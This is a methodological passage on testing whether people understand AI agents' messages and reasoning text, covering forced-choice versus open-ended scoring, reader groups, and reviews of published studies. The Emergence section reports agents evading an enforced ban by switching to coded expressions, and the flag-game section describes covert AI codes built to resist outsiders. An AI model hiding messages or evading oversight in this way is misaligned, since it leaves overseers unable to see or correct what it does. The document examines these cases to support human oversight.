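| Wrong or missing | Wrong | The reader didn't understand the message. | Whether both answers contain the same mistake |

Suppose 200 readers with the mix of understanding from the earlier example take both tests. We would expect 60 to get both right, 55 to write a wrong answer but choose the right option, and 85 to get both wrong. If the 140 who couldn't state the meaning had guessed blindly, about 35 would have chosen correctly. The other 20 correct choices suggest that some of these readers knew something or learned it from the options.

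The number of readers behind the 20 extra correct choices depends on how much those readers knew. A reader who has narrowed four options to two has a 50% chance of being right, 25 percentage points better than a guesser, so 80 such readers would produce the 20 extra choices, which is the 40% in the example. A reader who recognises the right meaning on sight is 75 points better than a guesser, so about 27 would be enough. The tester can reduce this uncertainty by asking readers to cross out the options they are sure are wrong before they choose.

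These estimates assume that people who don't understand the message choose the right option 25% of the time. If people who haven't seen the message choose it 40% of the time, we would expect 56 of the 140 to choose correctly without understanding it, so the 55 correct choices are not evidence of partial understanding.

The pattern can also suggest how to help readers. When many readers can't state the meaning but choose it confidently from a list, explaining a few terms may be enough. When most write the same wrong meaning and then choose the distractor that matches it, the wording is misleading them, and the agents need to change it. Mistakes spread evenly over the distractors suggest that readers have little idea what the message is about, so they may need to see more of the conversation.

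If a reader writes a critical misreading and then chooses the right option, the misreading still counts, because at work that reader might have withdrawn the paper before anyone suggested another reading. The tester should keep the two scores separate, because averaging 30% and 57.5% gives a number that measures neither what readers can explain nor what they can recognise.

Readers who will keep working with the agents should learn the right answers after the test. *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (2008) reports that the wrong options in multiple-choice tests can teach people false information, and that feedback reduces this harm. Without feedback, an operator might wrongly remember from the test that "cold hands" are authors who confess to lying.

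## Choosing reader groups and comparing their results

An engineer who runs coding agents all day will probably understand their messages better than an auditor who opens a log once a month. But the engineer also knows more about software, may have read the earlier messages, and may be a native English speaker when the auditor isn't. A tester who only compares engineers with auditors won't learn whether the auditors need a glossary, a programming course or access to the rest of the log.

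At least five differences between readers plausibly matter, and a tester can measure each of them separately.

| Difference | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | A short quiz on the field, such as how code review works, that gives nothing away about the test passages |
| Practice with AI output | Hours of use in the tool's own logs, plus a few recurring phrases to explain |
| First language | Languages spoken in childhood, plus a short vocabulary test |
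| Reading skill | Questions about a human-written text on an everyday subject |
| Knowledge of the earlier conversation | Questions about facts that appear earlier in the log |

### Why self-descriptions are not enough

People judge their own expertise badly, so testing readers is more reliable than asking them to rate themselves, though it takes longer. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 teachers in Taiwan a self-rating questionnaire and a multiple-choice test on AI. Correlations between parts of the questionnaire and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Even at 0.24, self-ratings account for less than 6% of the variation in test scores.

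In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three other studies and found a correlation of 0.055, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.16. All three came from one research programme, so they are weak evidence for an exact figure, but the result is consistent with the other findings. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) likewise reports that students' self-ratings didn't predict how they used a language model or how well they did on the task.

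*GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) is an objective 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI, developed using answers from 355 students. Its scores predicted performance on AI-supported tasks better than students' ratings of their own skill with ChatGPT. Verí also describes an objective 12-question test called AICOS-S, on which the median German-speaking adult gets 8 right. Both tests measure general knowledge of AI, so someone could do well on them without ever having read an agent's messages. The table therefore lists usage logs and recurring phrases as suggested measures of practice.

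Self-ratings of subject knowledge have similar problems. In one experiment on formal logic, some participants counted everyday arithmetic as knowledge of logic, and others counted speaking several languages as knowledge of linguistics. The researchers read the participants' explanations and lowered the ratings that looked inflated. They never raised a rating, so any experts who had underrated themselves stayed among the novices.

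### First language and the earlier conversation

The effect of first language may depend on the kind of output. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 students who had taken one introductory programming course. Each student predicted what a program should produce for three inputs, first from a description of the program and then from code written by Code Llama, an older language model.

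Students raised without English had a success rate of 68% on the descriptions, compared with 82% for those raised with English and another language and 88% for those raised with English alone. Zi and colleagues found no such effect for the code. Other students wrote the descriptions, so the study didn't directly test AI prose, but an agent's status report is more like those descriptions than like code. A tester who measured only how well people read the agent's code might wrongly conclude that first language doesn't affect how well they understand its reports.

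Knowledge of the earlier conversation is the easiest difference to study because testers can assign it. If a randomly chosen half of the auditors see the previous 50 messages and the rest don't, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a clear difference in scores can be attributed to the messages. Testers can also assign some practice by giving a randomly chosen half of the auditors an hour of training, but they can't assign a first language or ten years of programming experience.

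Differences between readers that testers can't assign, such as knowledge of software and practice with agents, often occur together. If every engineer in the sample uses agents daily and no auditor does, no statistical method can separate the effect of knowing software from the effect of practice with agents. The tester needs some engineers who rarely use agents and some auditors who use them a lot, even if such people are hard to find.

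The tester should also decide where to divide the groups before seeing any results. Otherwise they can easily try several cut-offs and report the one with the largest gap between groups. Keeping the quiz score as a number is often better still, since calling everyone above 12 out of 20 an expert treats a reader who scored 13 the same as one who scored 20.

### Recruitment, pay and effort

Groups recruited in different ways may differ in more than skill. Experts who answer an email from another researcher may care about the subject and work carefully, while people on a paid survey site may want to finish quickly. A gap between the two groups' scores would then partly reflect effort.

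Effort can vary a lot even between groups recruited from the same site. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with about 200 people who were paid $2.50 each. Participants read summaries of research papers and could open or skip each of five sections. The most complex summaries had the same text in all three studies, but participants skipped an average of 0.06 sections in the first study, 0.75 in the second and 0.49 in the third.

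The first and third studies accepted only "master" workers, whom the site recognises for good work, but the second did not. That may explain part of the difference, though participants in the third study also skipped far more than those in the first. Fatigue may have contributed, since the third study's other summaries were roughly 900 to 1,000 words long.

Filtering out careless answers can create a new difference between groups. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, collected 1,346 complete responses from 150 crowd workers. For some analyses, they kept only the 459 responses (34%) that passed an attention check and had completion times in the middle half. A tester who applied such a filter to crowd workers but kept every expert would be comparing selected novices with unselected experts.

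Dropouts cause a similar problem. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) recruited 397 people to read health summaries. Of these, 128 were eligible and completed a survey about themselves, but only 50 finished all the reading stages. Suppose 30 of 100 novices understand an agent's messages. If 60% of those 30 finish the test but only 30% of the other 70 do, the finishers include 18 who understand and 21 who don't, so the novices' score is 46% when it should be 30%. The tester should report how many people in each group started and finished.

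The effects of language are especially easy to confuse with those of other differences between groups. *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost* (2025) recruited non-native English speakers through flyers in Chinese immigrant communities and native speakers mainly through social media and the survey site Prolific. The non-native speakers were 27 on average and the native speakers nearly 43. Recruiting this way was practical because part of the native speakers' role was to be available when the non-native speakers were, but a comprehension test with the same groups couldn't separate the effects of language from those of age.

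When possible, testers should recruit both groups from the same pool and on the same terms. *Translating Legalese* (2023), a test of court-case summaries, recruited 120 people from Prolific and made sure that half had a college degree. People who supervise agents for a living may be too rare on such sites. If so, the tester can at least offer both groups the same hourly pay and the same bonus for correct answers, although $20 an hour may motivate a student more than a senior engineer.

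The plain control text also helps explain gaps between reader groups. Suppose experts score 60% on the original messages and 90% on plain versions, while novices score 20% and 70%. The gap is 40 points on the originals and 20 points on the plain versions. Effort, reading skill or subject knowledge may account for the 20 points that remain on the plain versions, and the original wording accounts for the other 20.

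### Experts and novices reading formal specifications

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared experts and non-experts on formal specifications, which state in mathematical logic what a system must and must not do. Supporters often call these specifications interpretable. The researchers first looked for evidence of this, and found that none of the 25 papers making the claim had tested it on anyone other than its own authors.

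For their own experiment, they recruited 62 participants, emailing research groups to find experts in formal methods and using a volunteer pool at MIT to find the others. Everyone learned the rules of a simple capture-the-flag game, studied the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each participant then judged 30 specifications, deciding whether a robot team would always win by following the specification, could follow it and still lose, or couldn't follow it at all. The specifications were shown as raw formulas, English text with the symbols spelled out, or decision trees.

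Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Scoring above the 33% expected from guessing among three options doesn't show that they understood the specifications, because half of the specifications were valid and someone who answered "always wins" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about the ones that allowed the team to lose, which are the ones an operator most needs to catch.

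Participants preferred the English text, but the presentation made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the whole problem. Thinking through everything a set of rules permits is also hard, whatever the notation.

Familiarity with formal methods correlated only modestly with score (0.28). Siu and colleagues note that formal methods experts don't usually check specifications by hand, and suggest that training in auditing might help more. A tester who wants to know whether expertise helps should therefore recruit people practised at the task itself, since knowing how agents are built may not help much with reading their logs.

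The 13 trained readers were also very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong. According to the laboratory's account in MIT News (2023), they did only slightly better than novices but reported far more confidence. Thirteen people are too few to show that experts in general can't sense their mistakes. But if other experts are like these, asking them to flag the messages they feel unsure about won't catch the ones they have misread.

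Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this among teachers. When they sorted the teachers into profiles, the one with high self-ratings and weaker scores appeared only among teachers who already had some AI education.

### Summaries for readers with different familiarity

August and colleagues ran three Mechanical Turk studies to test whether simpler text helps everyone. Each participant read summaries of three different research papers, each at a different level of complexity. The most complex version used sentences from the paper. The two simpler versions were written by a science writer in the first study, by GPT-3 in the second, and by GPT-3.5 in the third, with instructions to explain details instead of cutting them.

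After each summary, participants used five-point scales to rate how familiar they were with the topic, how easy, interesting and valuable the summary was, and how confident they felt that they had understood it. They did not take a comprehension test. The researchers also recorded skipped sections and requests for the original article.

In the first study, readers who had never heard of a topic strongly preferred the simplest version. They rated it 1.49 points easier than the most complex one and felt 1.16 points more confident that they had understood it. In the third study, where the simple versions kept nearly all the details and became much longer, these differences shrank to 0.36 and 0.42 points. Readers most familiar with a topic gave the versions similar ratings in all three studies.

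In the first two studies, the most familiar readers skipped more sections of the simplest summaries than of the most complex ones (0.68 and 0.90 more, out of five). In the third study, the extra skipping was among moderately familiar readers and in the summaries of medium complexity, so the pattern isn't very stable. Across the studies, people most often skipped the section on the research's limitations.

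Participants' ratings of their own familiarity may also be unreliable. The top rating was "I have written research papers on this topic". Participants chose it 0 times in the first study, 54 times in the second and 5 times in the third, although all three studies used the same papers. Only the second study lacked the "master" requirement, and it also had the most people removed for technical problems or cheating. Its finding about the most familiar readers depends on those 54 responses, some of which are probably untrue.

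Ratings can also miss differences in comprehension. In Guo and colleagues' study, crowd workers gave similar ratings to medical summaries written by people and by language models, but answered multiple-choice questions more accurately after reading the human-written ones. Higher ratings went with somewhat better scores overall, so ratings are still of some use. But the finding that beginners prefer simple summaries doesn't show that they understand them better, or that readers familiar with the subject understand every version equally well.

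### Does experience with AI help?

Recent tests don't clearly show whether people with more experience of language models understand AI output better. Of the 32 students in Zi and colleagues' study, 24 already used language models for coding, but those who used them more often weren't significantly better at reading AI-written code. The students correctly predicted all three outputs for only 32.5% of the pieces of code. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), 18 computer science students used a tool that explains how a language model works. Those with more experience of language models tended to answer more multiple-choice questions correctly, but the correlation (0.30) wasn't statistically significant. Levy and colleagues didn't find differences between reader groups in their test of reasoning text either.

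Experience could still be useful despite these results. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, and an observed value of 0.30 is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.7. The students also had a narrow range of experience, since nobody in either study was a professional who reads agents' output every day. Deng's claim that practice makes coding agents' compressed style readable is plausible but untested.

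Readers' experience may matter more for some texts than for others. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) grouped learners by how well they did at the start and found that short explanations by experts helped the stronger ones. Longer explanations by a language model gave no advantage over learning alone. The researchers describe these comparisons as exploratory. A terse message could also suit an engineer but be useless to a newcomer, and an average over all readers would hide that difference.

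### How the test format changes the gap

Suppose 60% of experts and 20% of novices understand a message. An accurate open-ended test gives a gap of 40 points. In a forced-choice test with four options, if those who don't understand it guess at random, the experts score 60 + 40 × 0.25 = 70% and the novices 20 + 80 × 0.25 = 40%. The gap shrinks to 30 points because guessing raises the novices' score more, as a larger share of them have to guess.

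When readers guess blindly among *m* options on questions they can't answer, the gap between two groups' scores is the gap in what they know multiplied by 1 − 1/*m*. For example, if one group knows 60% of the answers and another knows 20%, they score 80% and 60% on average with two options, so a 40-point gap shrinks to 20. The usual correction for guessing restores the 40 points for any number of options.

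Partial understanding can shrink the gap much further. Suppose the readers are as follows, and those with partial understanding can rule out two of the four options.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Understand fully | 40% | 10% |
| Understand partly | 10% | 70% |
| Guess blindly | 50% | 20% |
| Open-ended score | 40% | 10% |
| Forced-choice score | 57.5% | 50% |

The experts' forced-choice score is 40 + 10 × 0.50 + 50 × 0.25 = 57.5, and the novices' is 10 + 70 × 0.50 + 20 × 0.25 = 50, so the 30-point gap shrinks to 7.5 points. Correcting for guessing widens it only to 10 points, because most of the novices still get credit for partial understanding.

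Forced-choice scores can even rank the groups in the wrong order. Suppose a question has four options. If 40% of experts understand the message fully and the rest guess blindly, the experts will score about 55%. If 20% of novices understand it fully and the rest rule out two wrong options and guess between the other two, the novices will score about 60%. A tester who used only forced choice might decide that the novices need no help, although 80% of them couldn't say what the message means.

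Answer options can also widen a gap. In the example with 60% and 20%, suppose every novice who doesn't understand has the same misreading, and the test includes it as a distractor. Those novices will choose it, so the novice group scores 20% while the experts still score 70%, and the gap grows from 40 points to 50. Forced choice can therefore make two groups look more or less alike, depending on what the readers who don't understand believe.

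An experiment with programming students suggests that question format can affect whether a test shows a difference between groups. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026), students received either a varied set of AI-written explanations or generic ones. Their multiple-choice scores were nearly identical, at 88.8% and 87.8%, but the students with varied explanations did 7.74% better on open-ended questions. With scores close to 90%, the multiple-choice questions may have been too easy to show a difference. These groups differed in what they read, not in background, but the same thing could happen when comparing experts and novices.

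### Questions that are harder for one group

A gap between groups may also come from the wording of a question. Suppose the right answer to a question about the "cold hands" message is "Outside reviewers signed off on the paper". Someone who learned English as an adult may understand the message but think "signed off" means the reviewers stopped working, and choose another option. This is differential item functioning, in which a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

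To find out whether a question is unfairly harder for one group, the tester compares readers from each group who did equally well on the rest of the test. Comparing the groups' overall scores on the question isn't enough, because one group may really understand more. Here are invented results for one question, with 100 readers in each group.

| Score on the other questions | English first language | Other first language |
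|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 20 right (50%) | 10 of 40 right (25%) |
| Middle | 30 of 40 right (75%) | 20 of 40 right (50%) |
| High | 36 of 40 right (90%) | 15 of 20 right (75%) |

In the first group, 76% of readers got the question right, compared with 45% in the second. Part of this 31-point gap exists because more of the first group had high overall scores. If the second group had done as well on this question as the first at each level of overall score, 68% of it would have got the question right. The difference in overall scores therefore accounts for 8 points of the gap, and the other 23 are a difference between readers with similar overall scores.

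Statisticians usually express the remaining difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. At the low level, the odds are 10/10 = 1 for the first group and 10/30 = 1/3 for the second, a ratio of 3, and the ratio is the same at the other two levels. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the levels into one estimate, here 3, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 5.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no differential item functioning, and the interval excludes 1, so this question needs a closer look.

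Logistic regression does the same job without sorting readers into levels. If *p* is the probability of a right answer, *S* is the score on the other questions and *G* is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the model is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*S* + *b*<sub>2</sub>*G* + *b*<sub>3</sub>*SG*

If *b*<sub>3</sub> is zero, *b*<sub>2</sub> shows how much easier or harder the question is for that group at every score. If *b*<sub>3</sub> isn't zero, the difference depends on the score. For example, weak readers in both groups might find a question equally hard, while strong second-language readers find it harder than strong readers in the other group.

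If a flagged question is hard because of words in the question or its options, the tester should rewrite them, because operators won't see those words at work. If the difficult words are in the agent's message, removing the question would hide that one group can't understand the message, and would make the output look more legible than it is. Technical terms in the question need the same check. Zhang and colleagues suspect that questions about tokenization in an existing AI test may show only that teachers don't know the word.

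The method can only find questions that are unusually hard for a group compared with the other questions. If every question uses difficult English, second-language readers will do badly on all of them, and matching readers by total score will hide the problem. Matching them by their scores on questions about the plain control texts, with simply worded options, is fairer.

Checks for faulty questions often flag sound ones. In a test of 20 sound questions, checking each at the 5% level will flag one on average. If the score used to match readers by ability comes from only five or six questions, it measures ability so roughly that a real difference in ability between the groups can make a sound question look faulty. Flagged questions therefore need a second trial with new readers.

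### A regression for group and format

When experts and novices take both kinds of test on the same passages, one regression can estimate how the gap changes with the format. Let *p* be the probability that reader *i* answers correctly about passage *j*. Let *E* be 1 for experts and 0 for novices, and let *F* be 1 for forced choice and 0 for open-ended questions. The model is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*E* + β<sub>2</sub>*F* + β<sub>3</sub>*EF* + *u*<sub>i</sub> + *w*<sub>j</sub>

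Here β<sub>1</sub> is the gap between experts and novices in the open-ended test, in log odds, and β<sub>2</sub> is how much the options help novices. The interaction, β<sub>3</sub>, is how much the gap changes from open-ended questions to forced choice. A negative β<sub>3</sub> means the options help novices more than experts, so the groups look more alike.

The last two terms are random effects. *u*<sub>i</sub> accounts for some readers doing better than others in the same group, and *w*<sub>j</sub> accounts for some passages being easier than others. Without *u*<sub>i</sub>, the model would treat 20 answers from one reader as answers from 20 different people, and the results would look much more certain than they are. August and colleagues used a model of this kind for their ratings, with text complexity in place of test format, familiarity in place of expertise, and random effects for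 readers and papers. Siu and colleagues list familiarity and presentation as separate predictors without an interaction, so their finding that presentation made no difference on average doesn't show whether the English text helped novices but not experts.

In the example with 60% and 20%, ignoring the random effects, the experts' odds of a right answer in the open-ended test are 1.5 and the novices' are 0.25, a ratio of 6. In the forced-choice test, with scores of 70% and 40%, the ratio is 3.5. The interaction is the natural logarithm of 3.5/6, or −0.54. But blind guessing alone produces the higher forced-choice scores in this example, so a negative interaction doesn't by itself show that novices have partial understanding.

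To allow for guessing, the tester can change the model for the forced-choice answers to

*p* = 1/4 + (3/4)*q*

and put *q* in place of *p* on the left of the regression. In the same example, the interaction is now zero. In the example where experts score 57.5% and novices 50%, it is still about −1.37, because guessing can't explain why the gap shrank so much. The tester would then look at the novices' written answers and at which options they can rule out. As before, a trial without the passages can supply a better baseline than 25%.

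In the model above, expertise helps equally with every passage. In practice, expertise may help a lot with "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" and hardly at all with "a paper that ate three cold hands". The tester can let the gap vary by adding a random effect for expertise within each passage. Without that effect, a few passages full of programming jargon could produce a large gap that the tester would wrongly take as typical of the agent's messages.

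## What reader tests of AI messages and reasoning text have found

Researchers have rarely tested whether people understand AI messages or reasoning text. As recently as October 2026, Clark and colleagues noted that the effect of AI prose on readers' understanding had received "little academic attention". The best-known claim about human readers comes from Emergence's experiment with societies of agents, in which an agent wrote the message about the paper. That claim has had very little testing.

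### Who found the Emergence messages unintelligible?

Emergence set up eight simulated worlds with ten agents in each and observed most of them for 16 days. According to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*, seven worlds ran on one model each (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mistral Medium 3.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and Grok 4.3), and the eighth used a mixture. The Grok world died out on the fourth day. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions, and Baronchelli adds that nobody rewarded them for it.

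This was the laboratory's second such experiment, and the findings about language come from it. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform and the first experiment, which had five worlds, lasted 15 days and used older models.

News reports disagree about whether people or language models judged the messages. La Nación writes that the researchers couldn't understand many of them, and Euronews describes up to half of them as unintelligible to humans. The Insider, which studied the laboratory's full report, attributes the judgements to language models and states that the figures are not the share of messages that people working on the study failed to decipher.

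The Insider's version is the most credible because it describes the method, including the instruction the models received. If it is right, the unintelligibility figures did not come from tests on human readers, so there are no reader groups or comprehension scores to report.

The outlets also give different figures for the share of unclear messages.

| Agents built on | The Insider | La Nación |
|---|---|---|
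| Gemini | 40% | Nearly 55% |
| OpenAI's GPT | 35% | 50% |
| Claude | 30% | Over 40% |
| DeepSeek | Not given | 20% |
| Qwen and Mistral | Not given | Almost always below 5% |

La Nación says the share rose sharply in the first days, so its figures may be peaks, while The Insider's may be averages over the whole experiment. If so, Gemini's share must have been below 40% for part of the time. That would fit poorly with ČT24's account that people could follow the agents less and less the longer the agents talked. Resolving this would require the day-by-day figures.

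### What the experts said

The human evidence consists of expert impressions. *Gli agenti IA si inventano un linguaggio e un gergo tutto loro* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, reports that the Guardian showed some of the agents' expressions to linguists outside the project. One of them, Tony Thorne, compared the style to James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. ČT24 reports that he also likened it to slang and professional jargon, which bind a group together and can shut others out. Niall Curry, a linguist in Birmingham, suggested that shorthand might reduce the agents' computing costs. He also warned that people who don't understand an exchange can't be sure what the agents did.

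These are informed opinions about a few selected lines. Newspapers tend to quote the strangest sentences, so a random sample of messages might be much easier to follow. Nobody reports having asked Thorne or Curry to interpret a set of messages and scored their answers. The claim that the language baffled humans therefore rests on expert impressions and language models' ratings.

Emergence's researchers worked out some of the vocabulary. According to La Nación, they concluded that "clean null", which GPT agents used 863 times, meant that a signal's absence had been verified and was itself evidence. They took "name-first", which Claude agents used 1,065 times, to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it. They could not work out other expressions, including "mouthless action-change" and "True Kintsugi".

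La Nación puts the sentence about demurrage and oral memory in the second group, but Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) reports that the researchers interpreted "demurrage" as a tax on idle wealth. They apparently understood that word but not the whole sentence. An open-ended test could give partial credit for this, which a rating of "clear" or "unclear" can't show.

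SmarterArticles argues that these sentences are dense but can be worked out. It says "three cold hands" makes sense once you know what "cold read" means. A tester could easily check this by explaining "cold read" to a random half of the readers, then asking everyone what "a paper that ate three cold hands" means. If the half given the explanation did much better, a short glossary might solve a good part of the problem.

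That test could use phrases already in the press, but a fair estimate for the messages as a whole needs a proper sample. SmarterArticles reported on 23 September that the full transcripts behind the language claims were still unreleased and that the study had not been peer-reviewed. Until the transcripts are available, outsiders can't draw that sample or check the reference readings against how the agents used the words.

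### Observing an agent and understanding it

Satya Nitta, Emergence's executive chair, says in La Nación that people assume they can understand what an agent is doing if they can see what it says. He thinks this assumption may fail when agents interact for long periods, though this is not a reader-test finding.

The assumption holds only if the operator understands the message and the message is a good guide to what the agent is doing. An operator can understand the message and still be wrong about the agent.

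AGI, citing El País, reports that agents in a Claude world found that contact with outsiders, which the researchers had forbidden, helped their virtual economy grow faster. When the system enforced the ban, the agents reportedly stopped using the word "contact" openly and switched to coded expressions, but kept pursuing the same goal.

The share of messages rated unclear could miss the most dangerous misreadings, in which a reader finds a message clear but misunderstands it. The models that rated Emergence's messages had to decide whether a technically trained observer could recover the general meaning. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agents had written "water the garden" to mean "write to an outsider". The models might well have decided that an observer could understand that message.

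The episode is one secondhand report, and it doesn't show that the jargon in general served to hide anything. The Insider notes that Emergence's report also says shared jargon is not in itself evidence of deliberate concealment.

### Picking a flag from a description

Carmeli and colleagues had fifteen people take the receiver's place in the flag game. Each participant saw a description by GPT-4o and ten made-up flags, and had to pick the flag that fitted best. Some descriptions used special vocabularies that GPT-4o had developed. Participants hadn't seen these vocabularies, so they had to rely on ordinary English.

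The experiment had three conditions. "Natural" descriptions used ordinary language, "efficient" ones used a concise code that GPT-4o invented for the pictures, and "covert" ones were meant to be hard for outsiders to interpret. The table shows the share of correct choices, where guessing at random would give 0.10.

| Description | Word limit | People | GPT-4o as receiver | Average of four models |
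|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 5 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Efficient | 1 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Covert | 5 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

After the usual correction for guessing, the people's scores are about 83%, 37% and 23%.

There were only 15 participants, but the largest difference would be convincing even if each person had judged only one description of each kind. In that case, about 13 would have been right in the natural condition and about 5 in the covert one, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Even 5 out of 15 would be clearly better than blind guessing among ten flags, so people got some information from the covert descriptions. The evidence for a difference between 0.43 and 0.31 is much weaker.

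Natural and covert descriptions both had up to five words, so the word limit can't explain the fall in accuracy from 0.85 to 0.31. Efficient descriptions had only one word, so people may have done worse on them because of the code, the brevity or both. Brevity alone can evidently lower accuracy, since two copies of GPT-4o playing flag games in ordinary language scored 0.94 with five words and 0.78 with one.

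Carmeli and colleagues conclude that models can develop forms of language that are more interpretable to themselves than to humans. GPT-4o beat the human participants in every condition, by 12 percentage points on natural descriptions, 28 on efficient ones and 22 on covert ones. The larger leads on efficient and covert descriptions may not show a special advantage with its own codes, because percentages near the top of the scale leave little room for a lead. Measured in odds, GPT-4o's advantage was largest on the natural descriptions. Its odds of a right answer were about 5.7 times the participants' on those, compared with 3.2 times on the efficient descriptions and 2.5 times on the covert ones.

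GPT-4o may therefore simply have been better at the game. Carmeli and colleagues mention this possibility, and also that similar models may decode each other's messages more easily. Being an AI was not enough to do better than people, who did about as well as the average of the four models.

### Why the right flag doesn't prove that the reader can explain the message

In one game with real national flags, GPT-4o invented the word "Stripecross" and defined it as a diagonal black stripe crossing a red background. A reader shown this word and ten flags, only one of which has a stripe running across it, would probably pick the right flag. But the reader would learn the colors and the diagonal from the flag, because the word doesn't include them.

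The ten pictures work like the options in any forced-choice test. An operator who finds "Stripecross" in a log has no pictures to compare it with. If asked what the word means, the operator could answer "something with a stripe that crosses something", which leaves out most of the definition.

The other nine flags also affect how much a right choice proves. If most of them show stars and circles, understanding the word "stripe" is enough to choose correctly. If all ten have diagonal stripes in different colours, a reader who understood only that word has to guess. A high score can therefore mean that the description was clear or that the flags were easy to tell apart.

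A tester could learn more by asking people to describe or sketch the flag before showing them the candidates. Coders would then compare each answer with the real flag, feature by feature. The natural descriptions would probably still do well, since people could draw a flag from "blue with yellow ovals". The experiment doesn't show how many people who picked the right flag from an efficient or covert description could have drawn anything like it.

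The flag game's firm reference reading is an advantage over the Emergence messages, but the game covers only one kind of content. A flag description contains no request or decision, so a misreading can't lead to a harmful action, and readers don't have to work out its implications.

### Guessing which sentence influenced another

Levy and colleagues tested 80 people on which sentences in reasoning text influence later ones, rather than on what the text means. They made 50 questions from 30 reasoning texts in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved 15 simple school maths problems. For each question, participants saw a marked target sentence and four marked earlier sentences, and had to choose which of the four would change the target if removed.

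The right answers came from their deletion experiment, in which the model rewrote the target without one earlier sentence and with no randomness in its word choice. Another language model then compared the old and new versions on a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 2 or lower meant the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a score of 8 or higher meant it hadn't. The researchers checked 200 of these judgements by hand and agreed with all of them.

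Each question had one influential sentence and three drawn at random from those without influence. As a hint, participants also saw how the target sentence would begin if the influential one were missing.

All the participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. They had good reason to try, since they earned the equivalent of £11 an hour and the best-performing half got a bonus. The results include only people who passed the attention checks. The median time per question was 44 seconds, and people who took longer on a question were no more likely to get it right.

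The average score was 29.0%, compared with a chance level of 25%, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. With 80 people, an average 4 points above chance is unlikely to be luck, at least for these questions. But the margin is small, equivalent to knowing about 5% of the answers under the usual correction for guessing.

That average combines two very different scores: people got 37.8% on the DeepSeek-R1 texts and 20.9% on the Qwen3-32B texts. The Qwen3-32B score is below chance, which means something in the questions drew people towards wrong options. Levy and colleagues write that they avoided misleading distractors, and they did pick the distractors at random. But a randomly chosen sentence can still be very tempting if it looks like the obvious basis for the target.

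It isn't clear how far the difference between the models would apply to other texts. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between questions, so it shows only that other readers would probably find the same DeepSeek-R1 questions easier. A new set of questions about the same two models might give a smaller gap, or none.

### Majority votes and reader groups

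When participants' answers were counted as votes, the most popular option was right on only 40% of the 50 questions. On 25 of those questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, which would practically never happen if everyone were guessing. The most popular option was right on 40% of these too.

The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 42%. With 25 questions, 10 right answers make 40% and 11 make 44%, so 40% is more likely to be correct.

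The majority was right on 40% of questions, compared with 29% for individuals. If the most popular option were unrelated to the right one, the majority would be right on about 12 or 13 questions in 50, and would reach 20 or more (40%) only 1–2% of the time. The votes therefore contained some information, but the majority was still wrong more often than right. An operator who asked several colleagues what a model had relied on could easily get a confident, unanimous and mistaken answer.

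Levy and colleagues found no differences between reader groups. People with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics scored 28% and the others 30%. The 68 people who already knew about reasoning text scored 29%, and the 12 who didn't scored 30%. Education level, frequency of AI use and how well people expected to do didn't predict scores either.

These comparisons can't rule out moderate differences. The smaller group had only 12 people, so the data fit anything from familiarity with reasoning text raising scores by about 4 points to it lowering them by about 6. The overall average was only 4 points above chance, so a 4-point gain would double that margin. Scores near chance also make groups look alike, because people who are mostly guessing score about 25% whatever they know.

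The sample was also narrower than the researchers' phrase "universal failure" suggests. Everyone had a degree and spoke English as a first language, so the test couldn't compare readers by first language or show how people without a degree would do. The researchers didn't recruit anyone for skill at tracing what a model relied on, which is the expertise most likely to help.

### Can a reader fail this test and still understand the text?

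A reader can understand every word of the text and still fail this test completely. In one question, a model works out how many students in a dance class of 20 take jazz. It finds that 16 remain after the first 20% have gone to contemporary dance, writes "Let me calculate 25% of 16", and reaches the target sentence, "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." Most participants correctly said the target depended on "Let me calculate 25% of 16". In this question, the sentence that the target logically follows from is also the one that influenced it inside the model.

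In the example about the man who runs sprints, a careful reader would choose the earlier sentence that gave the length of each sprint. That answer would be marked wrong, because the influential sentence was the filler about breaking the problem down.

Suppose every participant understands all 50 passages perfectly and always chooses the sentence that gives the best logical support for the target. If that is also the sentence the model depended on in 29% of the questions, the group will score 29%. The reported average could therefore occur whether participants understood the text perfectly or hardly at all.

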